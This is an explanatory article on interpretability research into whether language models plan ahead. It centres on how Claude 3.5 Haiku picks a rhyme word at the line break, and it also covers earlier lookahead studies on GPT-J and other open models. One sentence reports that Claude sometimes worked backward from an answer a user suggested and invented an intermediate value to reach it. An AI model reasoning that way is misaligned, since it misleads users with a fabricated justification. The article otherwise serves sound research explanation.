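# Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and earlier evidence of lookahead in smaller neural networks

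## What it means for a network to look ahead, and how researchers test for it

A neural network looks ahead when it uses internal information about a later output or move to choose the present one. A conventional chess program looks ahead because its programmers wrote code to search through future positions. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so there is no written procedure to check, and researchers have to look for evidence of lookahead in the numbers inside the network. Lookahead is particularly puzzling in language models because they write text one small piece at a time and developers train them to predict only the next piece.

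In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model forms candidate rhyme words internally before it writes the line that will end in one of them. Other groups had already found signs of lookahead in smaller networks, including some that process text and others that play chess or the puzzle game Sokoban. How much these results show depends on what counts as planning and on the kind of test used.

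### How a transformer carries information forward

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of network that reads and writes text as tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

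Each position in the text has its own hidden state, a vector of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. Researchers also call this the residual stream at that position. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each hidden state. Within a layer, a feedforward component transforms the hidden state at each position using only that hidden state. Attention moves information between positions, but only from earlier ones to later ones. It assigns a weight to each earlier position, then adds a mixture of what those positions hold to the current hidden state.

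A hidden state therefore has two uses. At the top layer, it produces the prediction of the next token. At the layers below, every later position can attend to it. Suppose a poem has reached the newline that ends its first line. What the network computes there about the end of the second line may not help it pick that line's first word, but the result remains available at every later word, including the rhyme eight or ten tokens on.

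*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) explains how training can encourage a network to put such information there. Training reduces the total error across positions, ℓ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓⱼ measures the error of the prediction at position *j*. That prediction uses hidden states from earlier positions, so ℓⱼ also depends on the computation at each earlier position *i*. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the whole sum, and part of that adjustment changes the computation at *i* to improve the prediction at *j*. The result might be pre-caching, in which the network computes information that is useful only for later predictions, or merely breadcrumbs, which are information the current prediction needed anyway and later predictions can reuse.

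### Two ways to end a line

Take a couplet invented for the purpose:

> The gardener came in before the rain  
> and watched the drops run down the window pane.

An improvising model writes "and watched the drops run down the window" by choosing each word to follow plausibly from the ones before it. Only at the last word does it look for a noun that both goes with "window" and rhymes with "rain", and "pane" happens to fit. Improvisation could fail if the line began "and hung her coat behind the kitchen", because the sensible next word would be "door", and it is hard to think of a rhyme for "rain" that fits there.

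A planning model already has "pane" in its hidden state at the newline, and it writes "window" partly because it plans to end the line with "pane". If it had planned "train" instead, it would have written a different line, perhaps "and dried her boots and caught the evening train". The contrast between improvisation and planning comes from Anthropic's paper on Claude, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Researchers can't distinguish the two procedures by reading the poems, because both can produce the same couplet.

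In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require two conditions for planning. Forward planning means that an early internal representation causes a particular word or concept to appear later than the next token. Backward planning means that the same representation causes the model to write a context in which that word or concept fits. In the couplet, the representation of "pane" at the newline meets both conditions because it causes the model to write "window" and to end the line with "pane".

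A model can represent a word in advance and use that representation to produce the word, without using it to choose the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as early as "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing two tokens later. But the only word in between is "is", which is predictable without any knowledge of Texan geography, so the model is probably not planning backward. An article before a noun would be a better candidate for backward planning, because "an" is correct only if the next word starts with a vowel sound, as "owl" does.

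In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use the same two terms a little more loosely. Forward planning means forming an early representation of the goal, and backward planning means using that representation in the words leading up to the goal. They assess separately whether the planning succeeded. Backward planning succeeds if those words made the goal more likely.

Rhyme is a difficult case under all of these definitions, because a plan can concern a particular word ("pane") or only a sound (anything that rhymes with "rain"), and the sound is already in the first line. A model that improvises also needs the sound, and can use attention to retrieve it from "rain" when it predicts the last word. Altering the hidden state at "rain" can therefore change how the second line ends whether the model plans or improvises. An effect at the newline is more informative, because a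 line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information stored there must have come from another position. This is why so much of the research concerns the planning site, the position whose hidden state carries the plan and causally affects the later word.

### Reading, changing and checking

The weakest of the usual tests is the probe, a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from hidden states. For couplets, they collect the hidden states at the newline, pair each with the word the model later wrote at the end of the line, and train the probe on those pairs. If the probe can predict the end word for couplets it wasn't trained on, the hidden states at the newline contain information about that word. Ma and Rui trained a probe on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200. They also ran a control on ordinary text, where accuracy fell steadily with distance until,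 eight tokens ahead, the probe did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, and the couplet probe still predicted it far better than guessing from word frequencies would. The newline therefore holds more information about the rhyme word than hidden states in ordinary text typically hold about a word that far ahead.

Even if a probe can predict a later token from a model's hidden state, the model may not have planned that token. Hanna and Ameisen give the simple example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict "10" from the hidden state at "4", three tokens earlier. Yet the model only needs to add two to the last number at each step, so nothing in the network has to represent 10 at that point. The probe has learned that 10 comes three places after 4 in sequences of this sort. A probe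 can succeed in the same way on any text whose continuation is predictable from what is already there, including rhymed verse.

A flexible probe can also mislead researchers by learning to do part of the task itself, so Wu and colleagues probe only for quantities that the probe could not compute from the input. Ma and Rui note that the newline could pick up the rhyme passively. If attention there happens to weight the word "rain" heavily, the word's sound ends up in the newline's hidden state whether or not any later computation uses it.

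Hanna and Ameisen show that a probe can predict a model's later output from hidden states that are not enough to determine it. They gave several models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B at nearly every layer, and near 0.6 for two of the Qwen3 models. They then replaced the hidden states at that token, at all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in under 10% of cases in every model they tried, and the original one usually remained. The choice of animal may still have depended on hidden states elsewhere in the prompt, which the replacement did not change.

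That replacement is called activation patching, and it is a stricter test because it shows what happens when the information changes. An experimenter runs the model on a donor text, saves a hidden state, and substitutes it for the corresponding one while the model processes a recipient text. Ma and Rui call a location a causally active planning site only if the swap substantially redirects the output towards the donor's rhyme. The hidden state at the end of a prompt carries much besides the rhyme, so if the donor is a poem about the sea, the ending may change only because the recipient has taken on that subject. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, therefore uses minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the word that sets the rhyme. In the gardener example, the donor would be "The gardener came in before the night". If patching the hidden state at its newline into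 the "rain" version makes the second line end in "light", then that state carried the rhyme and the model used it.

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state instead of replacing the state. To build the vector, Maar and colleagues take 85 first lines from one rhyme family and 85 from another, average the hidden states at a chosen position within each set, subtract one average from the other, and multiply the difference by 1.5. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to a single line, which is an advantage over patching. The disadvantage is that researchers must also choose the steering strength, and a high enough strength can make the model produce a word in places where it would never otherwise have put it.

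A successful steering experiment does not always show that a model plans ahead. Steering right before the rhyme word raises that word's probability directly, so it works just as well on a model that improvises the rhyme. Jacopin therefore does not count a steering effect next to the output as evidence of a plan. Injecting a plan also shows that the model can act on one, but not that it normally forms one. There is better evidence that it does if the ending changes when researchers suppress a representation the model produced by itself.

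Even a clean result at the newline establishes only forward planning. The network might have moved the sound of "rain" to the newline and used it only for the last word, with no effect on "watched", "drops" or "window". To find backward planning, researchers have to check whether the plan affects the words in between. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) include this requirement in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count a representation as a plan if it encodes a future word and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one intermediate token, and removes the future word from the output. This definition is strict, since it excludes a plan that doesn't affect the very next token. But a change in the intermediate words doesn't show that the plan had made them fit the future word better, because any disturbance to a network can change its words.

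Maar and colleagues test whether the earlier words in a line fit its intended rhyme. They take the second line of a finished couplet, remove its last word, and hide the first line, so that the remaining words are the only cue to the rhyme. The model then supplies a last word again. If that word falls in the intended rhyme family more often than chance, the earlier words made the rhyme more likely. In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing". Without steering, the model Gemma2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "bathed in a golden" makes "light" a likely next word even without a rhyme scheme.

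This check has a weakness when applied to unsteered couplets. A first line about rain makes the second line more likely to mention windows, which makes "pane" more likely even if the model hasn't planned the rhyme. Comparing second lines that follow the same first line under different steering mostly avoids this problem, since the subject stays the same while the target rhyme changes.

### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

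Patching swaps a whole hidden state, and an averaged steering vector combines every difference between two sets of lines, so neither can isolate a single candidate word. Anthropic's researchers needed a more precise method to find that "rabbit" was active at a newline.

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so researchers look for features, directions in the network's activity that tend to stand for one concept each. One way to find them is to train a transcoder, an auxiliary model that takes a feedforward layer's input *h*, computes a long list of feature activations *z* = *f*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc), and approximates the layer's output as *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec. Training penalises activity in *z*, so nearly all of its entries are zero on any given token. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts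 that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. A planned-word feature is one that stands for a possible end word and is active before the line begins.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The largest version for Claude had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Replacing the feedforward layers with these features gives a substitute model whose parts are easier to interpret. An attribution graph maps how this substitute processes one prompt. Its nodes are active features, input tokens and possible outputs, and each link is weighted by one node's direct contribution to another. A researcher can therefore start from the word "rabbit" in the output and trace back to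 what promoted it and at which position.

The substitute is only an approximation. In a small 18-layer model that the team used for development, the best transcoder reproduced the original's most likely next token in about half of the test cases, which excluded easy ones. On each prompt, the method adds error nodes that fill the gap between the substitute and the original without explaining it. It also copies the original's attention weights and holds them fixed, so a graph can show that information about a rhyme went from one token to another, but not why attention sent it there. Two systems can also produce the same outputs through different computations. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

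For these reasons, the researchers treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test on Claude itself by raising or lowering the relevant features. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the substitute model predicts the results of such interventions. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the words Claude writes, partly because some of the agreement inside the network follows automatically from the way they intervene. When no planned-word feature turns up for a poem, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have no feature for the word the model had planned.

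## How Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it writes the line

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. To study how it rhymes, Lindsey and colleagues gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude took the most likely token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

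The researchers initially expected Claude to improvise, with features for the sound of "grab it" and for the poem's subject combining at the last word to favour "rabbit". When they traced what had promoted "rabbit", they found important parts of the circuit at the newline, before Claude had written the six words that lead up to the rhyme.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

In the attribution graph, features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features activate features for particular words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features are active on the newline, before Claude starts the next line with "His". On the last token before the rhyme, they activate features that Lindsey and colleagues label "say 'rabbit'", which make "rabbit" more likely to be the next token.

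Rhyming on "it" alone would allow "limit" and "visit", which are poor matches for "grab it". The full graph also has groups of features that promote the earlier sounds of possible end words, including one for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab". The model therefore seems to shortlist "rabbit" and "habit" by combining several partial sound matches.

This account is much simpler than the graph. The researchers sorted features into groups by hand, but they fixed the labels and groups before measuring any intervention, so they could not adjust them to suit the results. The account also leaves out influences that work against the outcome. In a late layer, a feature that becomes active just before "rabbit" makes "rabbit" less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. The researchers found similar features on other prompts and suspect, but are not certain, that these regulate the model's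 confidence.

Models also store other kinds of information on line breaks and punctuation. In the same study, features for harmful requests were often active on the line breaks that follow a user's message. Earlier researchers had found that models keep information about sentiment on commas, and about the date of a news headline on the full stop after it. Punctuation seems to be a convenient place to store results that later tokens will need. Features in Claude often stay active over several neighbouring tokens, but the planned-word features in this couplet were active only on the newline.

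### Changing the word on the newline

The researchers tested the graph on Claude itself by intervening at the newline in four ways: lowering the planned-word features, lowering the rhyme features, raising features for other planned words, and raising features for a different rhyme scheme. They measured the probability of the last token each time and reported that the planning features strongly influenced it.

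These first experiments left the words between the newline and the rhyme unchanged. A model that improvised its rhyme at the end of the line could find "rabbit" from the word "starving" and the sound of the first line, so changes at the newline should hardly affect its choice. Those changes did affect Claude's choice, so Claude was using information it had stored at the newline.

To find out where the plan takes effect, the researchers then intervened on one token at a time. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, boosted a "green" feature that had played the same planning role in another poem, and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". The intervention had an effect only at the newline.

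Steering at the last token before the rhyme had no effect, which is surprising because steering usually works most easily there. A likely explanation is that the "green" feature represents the word in general, while separate "say" features at the end of the line produce it. The "green" feature is active wherever "green" appears in a text, even misspelled. In the graph for "rabbit", the planned-word features act on the "say" features from the newline, so steering six tokens later may miss the step that turns the word into output.

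That explanation depends on how strongly the researchers steered the model, and their description of the sweep doesn't give the strength. Strength made a clear difference elsewhere in the same study. To make Claude produce a synonym where the prompt asked for an antonym, they raised the synonym features to six times their natural activity, and the change in output appeared at around four times. Steering at "starving" that did nothing at one strength might have produced "green" at a higher one. The safest reading is that the newline was by far the most sensitive position at the strength they used. The effective position may also depend on the model. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the newline has no causal effect in two small open models, where the effective position is the last token of the prompt.

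### The words on the way to the rhyme

These results establish only forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph, this time for "like", the fourth word of the line.

The same "rabbit" features on the newline appear in that graph. They promote a group of features that are active before phrases such as "like a", and these comparison features promote "like". The link makes sense because a man's hunger can be *like* a rabbit but can't *be* one. Hunger can be a habit, so "habit" needs no comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude changed the transition to one that suited "habit". This is the study's most direct evidence of backward planning, since it shows a representation of the last word changing a word three places earlier.

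They then repeated the earlier interventions but let Claude write the whole second line, taking 500 samples in each experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude could restructure the line so that it ended naturally in "habit". The random error on each frequency is within about four or five percentage points, but the estimates concern a single couplet.

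In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words in every poem, that is 35 successes in 50 trials, which is compatible with a true rate between roughly 56% and 81%.

The published successes vary a good deal in quality. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, Claude had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which has a new opening and setting. After a line about boxes of books, the "rabbit" injection produced pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". In both cases earlier words, such as "verdant" and "hop", lead towards the ending. Preparation is harder to see in the line about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green", where the model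 seems to have reached the injected word without finding a way to make it fit.

Three of the four printed "rabbit" lines contain the phrase "like a", as one would expect from the graph for "like". One of those three ends in "hare" ("Soft and slow like a timid hare"), although Lindsey and colleagues describe the examples as successes and define success as ending with the injected word. Either their scoring was a little looser than they described, or they included the row because its "green" version worked. The "hare" line suggests that the feature can represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word itself, and that Claude sometimes expresses that idea with a different word.

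"Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", "fall" or "Claude", so none of the printed endings rhymes with its first line. Claude did not correct the ending, although a model that retrieved the rhyme sound at the last word could have done so. The injected plan was evidently strong enough to override the rhyme, but these lines don't show whether a plan Claude formed by itself would be as hard to override.

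### How much the evidence covers

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, Claude may have improvised or the transcoder may have missed the plan. The injection test worked in 70% of cases, in poems that nobody had chosen for showing a plan, so a plan present at the newline appears able to influence the end of the line in most poems. This result is equally consistent with Claude often making plans that the transcoder misses and with Claude forming plans only some of the time but being able to follow one whenever it does.

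The researchers chose their detailed examples because the method had worked on them, and they call these case studies "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Their success rate of about a quarter covers prompts of all kinds, not just poems, and even a successful graph captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The carrot couplet therefore shows that Claude can plan a rhyme in this way, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

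The position sweep is even narrower. Jacopin points out that Lindsey and colleagues report no localization rate, the share of poems in which the newline is the most effective position. The 70% figure can't replace that rate because it measures how often an injection succeeds, and an injection that works at the newline might also have worked elsewhere.

Outsiders also cannot check the result on the same system. Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, and the experiments depended on its own interpretability tools, so Jacopin describes the finding as a "single-lab observation" until someone reproduces it on other models. Maar and colleagues call the study qualitative, which is fair, since most of its argument rests on close analysis of a few examples. Researchers can test the same idea on open models, but that can show only whether those models behave as Claude does. Results so far vary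 by model. Among the open models that Ma and Rui tested, for example, only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on rhyme information at the line boundary.

### What the researchers thought was new

Lindsey and colleagues describe the existing evidence of planning in language models as relatively limited, and credit several earlier results on lookahead in neural networks. One study found that the chess network Leela represents future moves that influence its present one, and others examined how recurrent networks learn to plan in Sokoban. In language models, researchers could sometimes read later tokens from the hidden states of earlier ones, and change those later tokens by intervening on the hidden states. Another group found that the line breaks between paragraphs carry information about the topics of later paragraphs. Lindsey and colleagues also cite a study that found no evidence of planning in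 small language models and tentative signs of more lookahead in larger ones.

Lindsey and colleagues call their example "particularly striking in several ways". They emphasize that Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once as possible endings, whereas a network that merely predicted its own future output might represent only "rabbit". The researchers could also change what Claude wrote by shifting the balance between the two words. They call these findings the "signatures of planning".

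The researchers describe working backwards from a goal as another hallmark of planning, and they found it in one other case study. When a user suggested an answer to a mathematical problem, Claude sometimes started from that answer and invented an intermediate value that would lead to it. Similarly, in the rhyme case, Claude starts with "rabbit" as the target and writes "like a starving" to lead up to it. Backward planning may also occur on a much smaller scale. A comment in the discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* on the forum LessWrong describes Claude choosing "An" over "A" because it is about to write "astronomer".

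Lindsey and colleagues also found the plan in an unusual way. They expected a different mechanism and changed their view because of what the graph contained, whereas a probe tests for something its designer already has in mind, such as the end word at the newline. The researchers concede that some details are easy to find by brute force, since a program can try every token and layer. Such a search could have identified the newline, but it would have been less likely to find the comparison features that connect "rabbit" to "like", because someone would first have had to think of looking for them.

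Accounts differ slightly on how surprised the researchers were. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that they had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the paper, said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* that he would have guessed beforehand that the model thinks ahead in various contexts. He called the rhyme case "the most compelling evidence we've seen of that capability". The two accounts are compatible, because someone can believe that a model looks ahead in general and still expect it to improvise a simple couplet.

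Lindsey and colleagues also say that the mechanism they found is basic. Claude represents alternative plans by activating several features in parallel, one for each word. That works for a choice between "rabbit" and "habit", but a plan for an argument or a computer program can't be a single feature picked from a fixed set. They suppose that features combine to represent more complex plans, but leave open how.

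### The same couplet on a later Claude model

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers returned to the carrot couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the tool, which translates a hidden state into English and back. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first writes a short description of a hidden state, and the second is trained to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the original states.

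At the newline after "grab it", the descriptions repeatedly mention a line or joke that will end in "rabbit", and some also mention "habit". They also contain plain errors. One quotes a sentence about wearing a white jacket that does not appear in the prompt. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and that errors about a model's internal reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text.

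Such descriptions are also difficult to use as evidence of planning because the copy that writes them is itself a capable language model. If the hidden state recorded only a carrot, someone grabbing it and an unfinished couplet, the copy might well come up with "rabbit" by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could in principle infer things that the hidden state doesn't contain. They therefore used the description to build an intervention.

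They edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The second copy turned both the original and the edited description into vectors, and the difference between the two, Δ, gave a direction for steering. They added it to the hidden state *h* at the newline only:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of *h*. At α = 0.5 and above, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common final words, appearing about equally often. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, partly because the text began to break down, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers reported that the steering worked about half the time overall.

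This is weaker evidence than the Haiku experiments. A vector half as long as the hidden state is a large disturbance. The edit also replaced the carrots with cheese, so it may have changed the poem's subject as well as its planned ending. In a poem about cheese, "mouse" is a likely word whether or not the model plans. The frequency of "house" is harder to explain by a change of subject. It suggests that the edit replaced both original candidates, much as "rabbit" and "habit" had been active together in Haiku.

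In a more precise intervention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole hidden state at the newline rather than adding a direction to it. They reconstructed the replacement from the edited description and rescaled it to the original length. On Claude 3.5 Haiku this consistently produced "mouse", provided that they used a translator for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning mechanism. A second method that doesn't use the transcoder therefore supports the original claim that Haiku's newline controls the rhyme, though it was tested by the same company on the same couplet.

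The replacement changed nothing on Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer from the one they used, that the reconstruction may lose part of the plan, or that the plan may be spread over several tokens. The first two would be faults of the experiment that a better translator could fix. If the plan is spread over several tokens, however, the single planning site found in Haiku is not a general feature of Claude models.

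## How later tokens were read from a single hidden state in GPT-J

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University and UMass Amherst studied how many upcoming tokens can be recovered from a single hidden state. This was a narrower question than the one Anthropic's work on Claude addressed two years later. They studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers that Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released in 2021. They used ordinary text rather than poems and did not call what they found planning. Later researchers asked similar questions about whole responses and upcoming paragraphs, and some called what they found planning.

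### Three ways to get "York" from "in"

The main example is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". At the top layer, the hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", and the model normally predicts "York" one step later, from the hidden state at "New". Pal and colleagues asked whether the state at "in" already contains enough information to also predict "York".

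Their simplest method is a linear map. Write *h*(*t*, *l*) for the hidden state at position *t* after layer *l*, *T* for the last token of the prompt, and *L* for the top layer. For each layer *l* and each distance *N*, they trained a linear function *f* so that

*ĥ*(*T*+*N*, *L*) = *f*(*h*(*T*, *l*)) ≈ *h*(*T*+*N*, *L*)

With *N* = 1, the function takes the state at "in" and estimates the top-layer state at "New". GPT-J's output step then turns that estimate into a token, which should be "York". A variant maps the state at "in" directly to probabilities for the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. The training data were 100,000 tokens from the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J.

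A linear map finds only information stored in a simple form, but GPT-J's own layers may be able to use more, so the second method uses GPT-J as the decoder. The researchers ran the model on an unrelated opening, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from "in", at the same layer. This is activation patching between two unrelated texts. If the model then writes "New York", the inserted state must have contributed the information, because nothing else in the text concerns New York.

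A handwritten opening may be a poor way to draw that information out, so in the third method the researchers replaced it with ten vectors that correspond to no actual words. For each layer, they trained the vectors to bring GPT-J's predictions after the transplant as close as possible to its predictions in the original text, while keeping GPT-J's weights fixed. All test cases at a given layer share the same ten vectors, so this learned prompt can't contain the answer to any one of them and can only make GPT-J better at using the transplanted state.

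In both kinds of transplant, the researchers supplied the correct tokens up to the one they were testing. They added "New" after the prompt when GPT-J had to produce "York", and "New York" when it had to produce "City".

### How often the later token came out

The test set contained 1,000 tokens from the Pile, each preceded by an average of 535 tokens. Pal and colleagues drew them only from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which excludes much of the harder text. A method succeeded if its most likely token matched GPT-J's most likely token at that point in the original text. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer.

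| Method | Two tokens ahead ("York") | Three tokens ahead ("City") | Four tokens ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant into a learned prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Transplant into a generic prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map to a future state | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |

A word-pair baseline, which predicts a token from the one before it using counts from 900,000 documents, reached 20.1% at two tokens ahead. The learned prompt more than doubled that. The generic prompt barely improved on it, so the transplanted state helped GPT-J very little without a specially trained prompt.

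The transplants' accuracy doesn't fall steadily with distance, and with the generic prompt it is even higher further ahead. This is probably because GPT-J also has three correct tokens to work from by the fourth token, not because one hidden state holds more about the fourth token than the second. Pal and colleagues computed the word-pair baseline only for two tokens ahead, so it can't show how much those extra tokens help. The linear maps aren't given those tokens, so they are a better guide to how far ahead a single hidden state holds information. Their accuracy roughly halves between two and four tokens ahead.

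With the learned prompt, accuracy for the second token peaked at layer 14, halfway up the network, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. Pal and colleagues conclude that the middle layers encode information about later tokens. The method may account for part of the decline above layer 14, because a later token can attend to the transplanted state only in the layers above the transplant. A state inserted near the top therefore has few layers left in which to influence "York".

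Accuracy also rose steeply with GPT-J's confidence in its next token. Two tokens ahead, the learned prompt was right in 26% of cases where that confidence was below 30%, 57% where it was between 30% and 60%, 77% where it was between 60% and 90%, and 95% where it was above 90%. Pal and colleagues suggest that users could trust the decoded tokens when the model is confident. But a model tends to be most confident in the middle of a set phrase or a long word, where the preceding text already determines several tokens. Multi-token names alone don't explain the result, since accuracy on them was 44%, slightly below the overall figure.

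The researchers turned the learned prompt into a tool, also called Future Lens, that shows the four tokens predicted from each hidden state. For "Marty McFly from", the layer 25 state at "from" decodes to "Back to the Future". Lower layers give places such as Australia and Boston, as if the sentence were about to say where he lives. The project's web page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023), describes information about the distant future as "very common" in hidden states, although the experiments went no further than four tokens.

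### What the transplant leaves open

The transplant goes beyond a probe because it changes what GPT-J writes. It shows that the state at "in" is enough for the model to write "York" after "New" in an unrelated text. But the state may have held only something like "the location of Madison Square Garden", rather than "York" itself, and GPT-J may have computed "York" from that once it had "New". GPT-J needed the location to predict "New" anyway, so this would be a case of breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues later tested that explanation by changing how they trained their models.

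Pal and colleagues also did not alter the hidden state at "in" within the original sentence. When GPT-J reaches "New" in that sentence, it can still attend to "Madison Square Garden", and it may get "York" from those words without using anything stored at "in". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, changing the planned word at the newline changed the end of the line, which is evidence that the model uses what it stores there.

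The experiment also couldn't have detected backward planning, such as Claude's choice of "like" to lead up to "rabbit". The researchers fixed the words between the hidden state and the target, so a different state couldn't change them.

Kim and Lee (2026) have since closed some of that gap for the choice between "a" and "an". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, they studied this choice in three open models with one to three billion parameters. They first looked at token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, and found a single direction that separates words that start with a vowel sound from other words. They fitted this direction on words such as "apple" and "banana", whose spelling matches their sound, and it correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, including words like "hour" and "university".

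To test whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee created artificial tokens that differed only along it and put each one in a Chinese sentence for the models to translate into English. As they moved the token towards the vowel side, the models' preference changed from "a" to "an". Using Future Lens, they also found that the hidden state that predicts the article already forecasts the noun, and that the sound of the forecast noun determines the article. The forecast of a later word therefore affects the word before it, but the translation prompts already contained the noun, so the models had to look only one word ahead and didn't have to choose the noun.

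### Whole responses and coming paragraphs

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined whole responses rather than single tokens. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict six properties of a response from hidden states taken from the prompt, before the model had written anything. Two properties were structural (the length of the response and the number of steps in a solution), and two concerned content (which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning). The last two were whether the model would answer a difficult question correctly and whether its verdict on a factual claim would be right.

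The probes beat chance on all six properties in models of seven or eight billion parameters. They also worked, less accurately, on datasets they had not been trained on. Dong and colleagues define response planning as the success of such a probe. This definition is lenient, because a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt's difficulty even if the model had not determined anything about its response. For example, a complicated maths problem needs more steps, and a model is more likely to get an obscure medical question wrong.

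They offer two further observations as signs of planning, and both have simpler explanations. When they asked the models to estimate the length of their own responses, the estimates were much worse than the probe's. They take this to mean that the hidden states encode more of a plan than the models can report. But the probe had been trained on many prompts paired with the true lengths, while the models had at most a few examples. They also found that probe accuracy started high, dipped in the middle of the response and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model outlines the response, concentrates on local wording, and then returns to the outline. The dip could also mean that, once the model is writing, it stores the same information in a form that the original probe can't use.

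The most direct objection comes from Appendix G of Hanna and Ameisen, where swapping the hidden states at the end of the prompt rarely brought in the other prompt's animal. The swap guaranteed that the new sentence began with the other prompt's first token, but the animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the sentences give little hint of which animal is coming. One introduces "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could fit that description. Dong and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

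Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to decode paragraphs written by Llama-3.2-3B from the model's hidden states at the blank line before each one. Their two methods closely resemble those used on GPT-J. One transplants the hidden states from every layer into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model write up to 128 tokens. The other uses a linear map to turn them into a vector that a separate model, SONAR, decodes into text. Neither method receives any of the original paragraph's words, which removes the main difficulty in interpreting the GPT-J transplants.

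For comparison, the researchers also gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph with no other context. They scored each text by its similarity to the original paragraph, with 1 as a perfect match. A blank prompt scored 0.20, the transplant 0.43, five revealed tokens 0.50, and the SONAR method 0.55. Llama with the full preceding text scored 0.82. The blank line therefore provided about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens. The SONAR method matched at least the general subject area in 76% of cases, but it reproduced details with some supporting facts in only 3%. For the transplant, the figures were 43% and 15%.

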